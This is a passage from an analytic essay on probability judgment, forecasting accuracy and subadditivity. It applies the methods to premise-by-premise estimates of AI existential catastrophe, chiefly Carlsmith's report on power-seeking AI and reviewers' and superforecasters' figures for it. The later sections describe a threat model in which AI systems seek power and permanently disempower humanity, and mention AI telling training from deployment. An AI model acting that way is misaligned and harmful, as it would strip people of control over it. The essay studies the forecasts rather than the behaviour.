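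One reason may be that ACH doesn't require the probabilities of the hypotheses to add up to 100%. Analysts score the evidence against each hypothesis separately, then have to turn the four scores into probabilities without help. Training aimed directly at probability has done better. Mandel had previously found that analysts' probabilities for two opposite outcomes added up to less than 100%, and that training them to lay out cases in a branching diagram of frequencies improved their performance.

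The study is limited as evidence about expertise. The analysts had 14 months of experience on average, and their knowledge of real countries could not help them with fictional tribes. The evidence was also cleaner than what analysts usually get. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier tests of ACH used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate. Their own experiment varied the reliability of the sources.

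### Repairing the totals afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also corrected each analyst's answers by replacing them with the closest set of probabilities that added up to 100%. In their example, an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, and the correction takes five points off each. This reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 reduced it to 9.

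The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because when Mandel and colleagues applied the same correction to random numbers, the error fell from 33 points to 21. Pulling inflated answers down towards 25% each helps almost anyone on this task, and the table shows that an analyst who repeated each tribe's share of the population would have come close to the corrected average of the whole group. Averaging did improve the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, but it did not improve the ranking from random numbers.

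The correction does explain why inconsistent people should be less accurate, at least when someone scores every item on their list. Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Take the analyst's original 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, and suppose the third hypothesis is true:

original score = 0.2² + 0.3² + (1 − 0.4)² + 0.3² = 0.58

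corrected score = 0.15² + 0.25² + (1 − 0.35)² + 0.25² = 0.57

The corrected set scores 0.01 better whichever hypothesis is true. In general, the penalty for inconsistency is the square of the distance between the original set and the corrected one, here 4 × 0.05². Someone who violates additivity therefore always loses some accuracy, but the loss can be tiny compared with the loss from not knowing the answer. A forecaster who gives 25% to each of the four hypotheses is consistent and still scores 0.75 every time.

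### How someone becomes a superforecaster

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran four forecasting tournaments on world events. University teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project outperformed the simple average of the crowd's forecasts.

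Each year the project designated the most accurate 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Luck alone would not explain this, because people who came top by luck should fall back the next year.

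According to Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, the superforecasters all had college degrees, and about two thirds had postgraduate degrees, in fields from law to photography. The tournament's questions covered too many topics for any of them to be an expert on all of it. Compared with the average forecaster, they scored higher on intelligence tests and on open-mindedness, answered more questions and updated their forecasts more often. Mellers and colleagues cite a comparison in which superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%.

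Some of this skill came from the project itself. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes training that took less than an hour a year. Some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning, and others learned to develop scenarios and to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Superforecasters' teams also shared more information than ordinary teams and reviewed more thoroughly what had gone right and wrong. In a 2015 class published by Edge, Tetlock attributed the project's performance to choosing the right people, letting them interact, training them, and running their combined forecasts through what he called an extremizing algorithm, which moves an average probability further from 50%.

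Because the project gave superforecasters better teams as soon as it selected them, we cannot say exactly how much of their later accuracy was due to talent. More important here, the tournament's questions had horizons of a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. The results are therefore weak evidence about judgments of events decades away, such as the AI catastrophes that superforecasters later gave estimates for.

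### Accurate, consistent, hard to unpack

People often conflate three claims about superforecasters. The first is that they are more accurate, which the tournaments support well, within those limits. The second is that their probabilities are more consistent with one another and with the rules of probability. The third is that they resist unpacking, so that a more detailed wording doesn't change their answers and the probabilities of the parts don't add up to more than the probability of the whole. Any one of these could be true of a person without the others. Tetlock's foxes, for example, forecast well but then gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

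Mellers and colleagues tested the claim about consistency in two online surveys comparing superforecasters with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates. The second survey, which 67 superforecasters answered, included five Bayesian reasoning problems. In one, 10 of every 1,000 people have HIV, all ten test positive, and so do 40 of the others. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 10 in 50, or 20%, chance of being infected. The table gives the share of each group who came within one point of the right answer.

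| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A positive HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Which jar a cookie came from | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| A cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| A positive breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Which urn a ball came from | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters did better than regular forecasters on every problem, but fewer than half of them solved three of the five, and those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as anyone else who did. Mellers and colleagues infer that superforecasters are more likely to know Bayes' rule or think to apply it. The regular forecasters in the survey had received no training in probabilistic reasoning and had worked alone, so the comparison doesn't separate ability from instruction.

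In the first survey, with 173 superforecasters, 77% chose the more informative of two medical tests, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. On a harder problem about which information would identify the sender of a coded message, 41% of superforecasters chose correctly, not significantly more than in the other two groups.

None of these problems involves judging both a whole and its parts. They show that superforecasters are better at combining figures given in a question. Subadditivity arises earlier, when people estimate the figures themselves, and a forecaster can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to probabilities that add up to 130%.

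A newer questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, comes closer to measuring additivity. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein developed it in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (2025) to test how well people understand and apply rules such as the one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale were also more accurate, and the score predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic measured. An earlier poster, *Developing and validating a method of coherence-based judgment aggregation* (Ho and Budescu, 2020), lists separate scores for two-way and three-way probabilities, and for probabilities over time and distance. When people retook the test after a week, their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.76 with their first scores, so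 the scale measures something fairly stable about a person.

The three-way items come closest to testing subadditivity, but a questionnaire about the rules of probability makes people think about those rules. Someone can know that three probabilities must add up to 100% and still give 30% to each of five causes of a war when the questions arrive in different months. Ho and colleagues' result is good evidence that people who understand probability forecast better, but much weaker evidence that they would give the same answer to a general question and a detailed one.

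Researchers have also used consistency to decide whose forecasts to trust. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, gave more weight to people whose answers to related questions were consistent, and found that this improved the combined judgment. Mellers and colleagues report that the gain over a simple average has exceeded 30% across several such studies. The method did not improve the intelligence analysts' combined judgment, perhaps because they all had the same information and so consistency was not a sign of knowing more. This weighting relies on more consistent people being better informed, which can be true even if all of them are somewhat subadditive.

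### The missing experiment

The nearest thing to a test of unpacking compares forecasts over different lengths of time. Mellers and colleagues list scope sensitivity among superforecasters' skills, meaning that their probabilities change suitably when a question covers a longer period, a larger area or a bigger quantity. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives an example. One group of forecasters judged how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and a different group judged the same for six months. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

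These figures bear on subadditivity because six months consists of two three-month periods. If the government had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and a 41% chance of falling within six, it had only a 1% chance of falling in months four to six. Hardly anyone asked directly about those later months would have said 1%, so the estimates for the two periods would almost certainly have added up to far more than 41%. The superforecasters' figures leave 9% for the second period, which someone might plausibly give. If a separate group had estimated 13% for that period, the superforecasters' judgments would still have been subadditive, but by much less.

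Sensitivity to time may not carry over to a list of causes. A forecaster can estimate a six-month probability from the three-month one, since a 15% risk in each period gives about 28% over both, but no similar calculation relates the probabilities of a coup, a military defeat and a negotiated exit. Superforecasters also share the open-mindedness that made Tetlock's foxes vulnerable, so imagining each route in detail could raise their totals more than other people's. Their training works against this, because someone who remembers that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100% will check. That check works only when the forecaster can see all the options, and it would not have helped the doctors who read about the actress, because their figures already added up.

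Neither the surveys by Mellers and colleagues nor the Assad comparison settles this, because neither gave some superforecasters a general question and others the same question divided by cause. A simple experiment would be to randomly assign some superforecasters to estimate the probability that a government will fall, and others to estimate separately the probabilities that it will fall through a coup, a military defeat, a negotiated exit or any other cause.

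Finding enough superforecasters is harder. Suppose their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, similar to the spread among Cahan's doctors, and the detailed wording raises the average by 10 points. Two groups of about 63 would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Having separate groups judge the whole and each of three causes would take about 125 people per group, or 500 in all, which is nearly three times the number of superforecasters who answered the larger of the two surveys.

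## Lists of routes and chains of premises

A forecaster can divide the fall of a government into a list of routes, such as a coup, a military defeat and a negotiated exit. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe sometimes do the same, giving separate figures for someone using AI to make a weapon, people losing control of an AI system, and everything else. Any one of these routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, so if they exclude one another, their probabilities add up to the probability of catastrophe.

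Other people divide the argument into a chain of premises that must all hold. For example, developers build AI systems capable of seizing power, some of those systems try to seize it, and nobody manages to stop them. Each premise gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and the probabilities multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Writers on AI risk often call a list a disjunctive model and a chain a conjunctive one. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a disaster is at least as probable as each condition in a disjunctive model, and at most as probable as each condition in a conjunctive one.

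Almost all the experimental evidence on subadditivity concerns lists, such as causes of death or possible outcomes of a lawsuit. We can't assume these results carry over to chains, because adding inflated figures always gives an inflated total, while multiplying slightly wrong figures can give an answer that is too low.

### Adding errors and multiplying them

The random-error formula, which Costello and Watts derived from the idea of misremembered cases, allows a direct comparison. On average, someone with an error rate d estimates an event of probability p at (1 − 2d)p + d. Take an event with a true probability of 40%, and let d be 0.1:

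- Judged whole, the event gets 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.42.
- As a list of two routes with a probability of 0.2 each, it gets 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52.
- As a chain of two steps with a probability of 0.632 each, it gets 0.606 × 0.606 = 0.367.

As the earlier calculation showed, a list of k routes always exceeds the whole by (k − 1)d. The chain always comes out below it. Let a be the probability of the first step and b the probability of the second given the first, so that the event has probability ab. Then:

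estimate for the whole = (1 − 2d)ab + d

product of the two estimates = [(1 − 2d)a + d] × [(1 − 2d)b + d]

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives:

whole − product = d × [(1 − 2d)(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)) + d]

If d is at most 0.5, the point at which memory is no better than a coin toss, no term inside the outer brackets can be negative, so the product is smaller than the estimate for the whole by at least d². Splitting any step of a longer chain in two also lowers the answer, because it replaces one factor with two whose product is smaller and leaves the other factors unchanged.

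The next table applies the formula, again with d at 0.1, to events divided into six equally likely routes or six equally likely steps.

| True probability | Judged whole | Sum of six routes | Product of six steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 82% | 132% | 48% |
| 40% | 42% | 92% | 24% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 4% |
| 1% | 11% | 61% | 1.1% |

The list adds the most error to estimates of unlikely events, and the chain to estimates of likely ones. For the events at 5% and 1%, the chain is much more accurate than the direct estimate, because a product of six estimates can average less than d and a single estimate can't. But no product of six can average more than 0.9⁶, or 53%, so someone who was certain of all six premises would still get about even odds.

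How far a chain's estimate falls short depends heavily on d. The Dublin students' answers about the weather implied a d of about 0.25, which gives an estimate of 10% when the 40% event is split into six steps.

All of this assumes that people judge a conditional probability, such as the chance of B given A, like any other, but Costello and Watts exclude conditional probabilities from their 2012 model. If people instead worked out the second step by dividing their estimate for "A and B" by their estimate for A, multiplying the two steps would return their estimate for "A and B", and the shortfall would disappear. If people make more errors on the later steps because conditional questions are harder, the shortfall would be larger than in the table.

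### Describing how a premise could fail

Support theory gives a different reason to distrust a chain of premises, which is that the estimate for each premise depends on how fully the question describes the ways it could hold and the ways it could fail. The theory predicts no automatic error in either direction, because each premise either holds or fails and binary complementarity therefore applies.

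Suppose a person's support is 60 for "the premise holds" and 40 for "the premise fails", so that they give the premise a probability of 60%. If the question lists several ways the premise could fail, and this raises the support for failure to 60, the estimate falls to 50%. If the question instead lists ways the premise could hold, and this raises the support for holding to 80, the estimate rises to 67%. For a chain of three such premises, the product is 22% with neither list, 13% with the ways each could fail listed, and 30% with the ways each could hold listed.

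Few arguments about AI describe both sides in equal detail. A writer who thinks catastrophe unlikely will tend to discuss how developers might notice the danger in time, while a writer who expects it will discuss how they might miss the danger. Either can move the reader's estimate without saying anything false, and has probably moved their own in the same way. Implausible examples could have the opposite effect, as they did in studies by Sloman and colleagues and by LeBlanc.

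### When a detailed story beats its own parts

Experts also make errors about whole chains, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 103 internists from the Boston area read about cases such as a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and ranked six possible symptoms by probability. One item was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with this condition. Another paired it with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, the doctors ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time.

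Of 62 doctors asked how they had interpreted "partial paralysis," 60 said they had assumed only that it was among the patient's symptoms, so their error did not come from reading it as the only symptom. Tversky and Kahneman showed a separate group of 24 physicians their own errors on the same questionnaire. The physicians didn't defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

Training in probability did not reliably prevent people from judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. On similar problems about people's jobs and hobbies, doctoral students in decision science at Stanford made this error 83% to 85% of the time, much like undergraduates. Other graduate students, who had taken several statistics courses, rated the two key statements on a scale in a version that made the connection between them obvious, and 36% still rated the conjunction as more likely.

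The doctors only ranked the symptoms, but Tversky and Kahneman also collected probabilities in July 1982 from 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations in the same year, and the average estimate was 0.47%. In a second problem, the average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

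Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a question mentions a cause, people naturally consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. For example, relations might well break down after an invasion, and this high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both events will happen. Tversky and Kahneman warn that using scenarios to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading, because a smooth sequence of likely steps seems more probable than an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways.

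Random error doesn't easily explain these results. If the error rate is the same for every description, the average estimate for two events together can't be higher than the average for either one, and at most half of people should rank the pair higher. Costello and Watts attribute the rates above 80% in early tests to peculiarities of those tests, and cite later ones in which the rate was usually 50% or lower. A higher error rate for descriptions that contain "and" could produce the forecasters' figures, because even a little extra error matters when the estimates are below 1%.

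This makes it hard to interpret a gap between an expert's direct estimate and the product of their probabilities for the premises. An expert might give an AI catastrophe 14% when asked directly, but give the premises probabilities that multiply to 4%. In the table above, those are the average answers for an event with a true probability of 5%, so the direct estimate is further off. But the probabilities for the premises may be too low because the expert had just read a long account of how each premise could fail. Or the direct estimate may be too high because the expert had a vivid scenario in mind, like the forecasters in Istanbul. Even there, the error could have been made by the group that judged only the break in relations, if those forecasters had not thought of an invasion and so gave too low a figure.

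The two figures may also both be right, if the direct estimate covers routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

Agreement between the two methods is not a much better test. For example, the 40% event could have two routes of 20%, each requiring two equally likely steps. With d at 0.1, multiplying the step estimates within each route and adding the two products gives 42%, the same as the direct estimate. The errors from adding and multiplying happen to cancel, although every estimate is distorted.

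### The charge against multiplying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that building superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, calls one misuse of chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. According to the Alignment Forum article *multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25% for the two remaining stages.

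That error alone doesn't make Silver's forecast far too low. With 50% for each of the first four stages and 75% for the last two together, his forecast would have been about 5%. To get a much higher figure, Silver would also have had to give Trump better odds in the early stages.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. The first is not updating enough when imagining that the earlier stages have happened. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The chance of heads on the first toss is 75%, and someone who uses 75% for each of six tosses will put the chance of six heads at 18%. The real chance is 51%, because after five heads the coin is almost certainly two-headed and the sixth toss is 98% likely to be heads.

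The second mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome. The third is that people tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable. The random-error formula predicts this, but Yudkowsky goes further and advises against the whole approach, which he calls "a doomed methodology".

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, applied the charge to a report by Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy, which multiplies six premises to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power. Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n premises end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and he found it suspicious that Carlsmith's answer of about 5%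 fell between them. This is the extreme case of the formula, where d is 0.5 and every estimate is 50% whatever the truth. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% on a three-premise version of the argument and 69% on the six-premise version. This is a single case, and he knew what he was looking for, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

Carlsmith had also restated his premises positively, as claims about how things could go well. Soares thought this didn't help, because the negation of a chain of premises for catastrophe is a list of ways to survive, and middling probabilities for the items on that list push the estimate of survival towards certainty. He is right under the formula, because binary complementarity means that negating each premise leaves the final answer unchanged. Soares wanted Carlsmith to compare the chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival.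 In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, objected that the premises prompted readers to consider whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when the question should be whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. In a hypothetical case where ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 65%, but someone who pictures a single developer will answer closer to 10%. Lifland also argued that some premises may deserve very high probabilities that people avoid because they sound overconfident. Carlsmith accepted that the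 report might have put more emphasis on the need to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system.

### Replies from people who multiply

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He denied looking for a low answer, saying he had set a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the estimate had passed it. He conceded that it is hard to imagine a surprising run of successes as if it had really happened, and that an earlier version had so many "other" categories that failure for other reasons came to 75%.

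Kaufman defends the method in general by noting that businesses often estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step in between. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can count how many people complete each step, and nobody has such records for the steps of an AI catastrophe, so the method's success in business is weak evidence that it works for AI catastrophe. Kaufman is more persuasive when he objects that two examples can't show whether the method usually fails, though this objection applies equally to his own defence.

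In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is the right response. The skill is in choosing premises that match how the event would come about. If one hidden factor makes several steps likely together, it should be a premise, as with the possibility that Trump was simply a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith doubts that any such factor strongly links how hard AI systems are to control with how soon they arrive, except perhaps the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

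Carlsmith also questioned Soares's chain for survival, because humanity might survive without all three conditions. For instance, a competent response might come in less than 20 years. This matters more than the psychology, because multiplying the probabilities of conditions that are not all necessary gives the probability of only one route, and the total probability may be much higher. Carlsmith thought that routes outside his own premises were unlikely to account for most of the risk, but experiments on judgment cannot show whether he is right, because that depends on facts about AI.

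The dispute resumed in 2025 after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk in five stages, each a way that catastrophe might not happen:

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Probability, if the earlier ones fail |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% |
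| Better safety methods solve the problem | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five safeguards fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since each probability was conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. He added that people also make the opposite error by forgetting to multiply at all.

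Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that calling a figure conditional doesn't mean one has updated far enough. He objected especially to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step. Someone could just as well divide survival into a hundred years and, knowing little about 2093, give humanity a 99% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying those chances would give a 63% chance of everyone dying within the century. The random-error formula gives the same figure for someone who is certain that humanity will survive every year but has a d of only 0.01. Long chains can therefore exaggerate a danger just as easily as hide it, depending on which outcome the writer divides into steps.

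Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, including people misusing an AI that does what they ask, and a gradual loss of human influence. The blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8%. If that doesn't overlap with the five-stage estimate, the total is about 10%, and the five stages account for only a quarter of it.

Soares likewise recommends combining chains with lists of alternative routes. This corrects for real omissions, but it also introduces the error that the experiments on doctors, mechanics and analysts document best. In the random-error model with d at 0.1, an expert who believed an extra route was impossible would still add an average of ten percentage points to the total for it.

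## Premise-by-premise estimates of AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability for each step of his argument that AI systems will take power from humanity. Most of the 12 people invited to review the report did the same, as did 21 superforecasters in 2022. Nearly all of them also gave an overall probability. If any of them judged the overall risk differently from the individual steps, the product of their step probabilities should differ from their overall figure.

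### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He worries that some of them will seek power in ways nobody intended, because something is wrong with their objectives. All six premises concern the period up to 2070:

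| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Probability | Probability that every premise so far holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
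| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He gives a 20% chance that the incentives are weak, mostly because collections of specialised programs might do the work instead. He gives the fifth premise 40% because people might respond to a trillion-dollar disaster, which would cost about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, before they lost control altogether.

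Carlsmith reported the result as about 5% and called it unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. This is an informal version of asking an expert the same question twice, and it suggests that at least one careful expert's answers vary in the way the random-error account requires.

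In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, but raising each of the first five by no more than 11 percentage points, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would double the product to 10%.

He knew of the criticism of long chains of premises, and as a partial check he condensed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to about 4.6%.

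The short version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every future that the long version covers and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least as high as the 5.1% from six premises, but it is half a percentage point lower. A difference that small could easily come from rounding. It does go against the usual worry that longer chains produce lower estimates. But Carlsmith says he tried to make his figures consistent across the versions, so their agreement is not independent evidence that using six premises left his estimate unbiased.

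The argument could also be divided into a different number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents much the same argument but has a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. It also separates having goals that conflict with human ones from seeking power to achieve them. Someone who gave probabilities to these claims would be estimating nearly the same event, but dividing a step in two tends to lower the answer, as the random-error formula showed.

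### The invited reviewers

Nine of the 12 reviewers gave figures for all six premises and for catastrophe overall. The products below are new arithmetic on their published figures:

| Reviewer | Product of the six premises | Overall figure reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
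| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 2.3% | 2% |

Every overall figure except Kokotajlo's equals the product of the premise estimates, give or take rounding. Of the other three reviewers, Soares gave 77%, the product of his estimates for his three premises, and David Wallace gave 2%, close to the 1.7% implied by the five premises he answered. The third, who was anonymous, skipped a premise.

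Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, gave each of the six premises at least 75%. His figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. Random error could produce this gap. Under the earlier formula, a person with an error rate of about 0.076 would give 65% to the whole event and 44% to a chain of six equally likely steps. But Kokotajlo's review raised the multiple-stage fallacy and argued for giving some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than average, so his 65% may be a deliberate correction to the product rather than a separate judgment.

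An overall estimate can also exceed the product of the premise estimates because it covers more scenarios. Lifland gave 30% for catastrophe through the six premises, but 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe brought about by AI in any way. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his 5% for power-seeking systems that don't fit all of his premises, such as one that someone builds out of scientific curiosity despite little incentive.

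### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith at the time, hired the forecasting company Good Judgment under a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. Twenty-one superforecasters worked through the premises individually in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and the other eleven as non-experts.

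Three of the 21 gave overall answers that are too vague to compare, such as "20% or around 0%". For 13 of the other 18, the overall figure matches the product, again allowing for rounding. These are the five that don't match:

| Superforecaster | Six premises, in order | Product | Overall figure reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI expert 4 | 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.41% | 15% |
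| AI expert 10 | 91.5%, 89%, 49%, 0.054%, 29%, 78% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 20%, 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20%, 99% | 16% | 12% |

The largest gap belongs to AI expert 4, whose overall figure is about 700 times the product. Multiplying one premise at a time shows where the figures come apart:

- APS systems become possible: 67.5%
- and there are strong incentives to build them: 0.675 × 0.72 = 48.6%
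- and safe ones are much harder to build: 0.486 × 0.70 = 34%
- and some cause a trillion dollars of damage: 0.34 × 0.07 = 2.4%
- and humanity loses power permanently: 0.024 × 0.05 = 0.12%
- and this is an existential catastrophe: 0.0012 × 0.06 = 0.007%

The probability that the first four premises all hold is already below 5%, and adding the last two cannot raise it. So if the six answers are the probabilities the question asked for, 5% cannot be this person's probability that all six premises hold.

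The forecaster's estimates for the later premises may not be conditional on the earlier ones. The last three premises got 7%, 5% and 6%, all close to the overall estimate of 5%. Someone who forgot to assume that the earlier premises held, and simply judged how likely each event was by 2070, might give similar figures like these. Multiplying them would then count the same doubts several times. The forecaster declined to publish the review, so we can only guess whether this happened.

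Other answers to the last premise raise the same suspicion. Forecasters had to estimate the probability that a permanent loss of power by nearly all of humanity, once it had happened, would be an existential catastrophe. Of the 20 superforecasters who gave a figure, nine put it at 95% or more and seven at 20% or less. This could be a disagreement about values, since someone may think a world run by AI systems would go well, but one forecaster's answer of 0.1% looks more like an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is to happen at all.

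AI expert 10's mismatch comes at least partly from averaging. This person answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and the published figures are averages of the two sets. The product of the averaged premise probabilities can differ from the averaged overall probability even if each set is consistent. But averaging can't explain the whole gap, because any two consistent sets with these premise averages would give an average overall figure of at most about 0.03%.

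Non-expert 6 is the only person whose overall figure is lower than the product of the premises. This is the clearest inconsistency in the table, because routes to catastrophe outside the six premises can explain an overall figure above the product but not one below it. Two of this person's answers were 100%. Perhaps the forecaster saw a result of 16%, doubted that anything in the chain was certain, and lowered the total without changing the premises.

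### A total calculated from its parts

The 13 matches out of 18 are not evidence that Good Judgment's superforecasters are unusually careful with probability, as they are supposed to be, because the matching figures almost certainly came from multiplication. One forecaster reported 0.000002%, or one in 50 million, and another 0.000009%, or about one in 11 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition, so the figures look calculated.

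A person who calculates the total from the premises will always be consistent, even if the premise estimates are wrong. In the earlier example, an event has a true probability of 5%, and someone with an error rate of 0.1 puts it at 14% when asked directly and at about 4% through six premises. If the survey asks for the premises first and the person then enters 4% as the overall figure, the two numbers agree, and the survey does not reveal the ten-point gap between that figure and the direct judgment.

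This leaves Kokotajlo and the five superforecasters as the only people whose overall figure adds some information beyond the product of their six estimates. Five of these six people reported an overall figure higher than the product. Both the random-error account and the multiple-stage fallacy predict a difference in this direction, but if people were equally likely to miss in either direction, at least five of six would still be higher about 11% of the time. The six are also not a random selection, because someone who multiplies their estimates and thinks the answer looks about right has no reason to report a separate figure.

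Even a gap that survived these objections would not be the kind of subadditivity measured in the experiments on doctors and lawyers, because those experiments used lists of possibilities and these estimates use a chain of premises. The two findings could have the same cause, but neither would establish the other.

Good Judgment tried to get direct estimates by adding a survey question that the invited reviewers had not received. After describing the multiple-stage fallacy, Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from what they would have said if they had estimated the whole directly, and in which direction.

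The question was sensible, but it came too late. The forecasters had already given six figures, and anyone who had multiplied them knew what direct estimate would be consistent with them. The wording also told them the expected direction of the bias, so a forecaster who reported a higher direct estimate might have been agreeing with the description. A better design would have asked some of them for the overall figure before they saw any of the premises.

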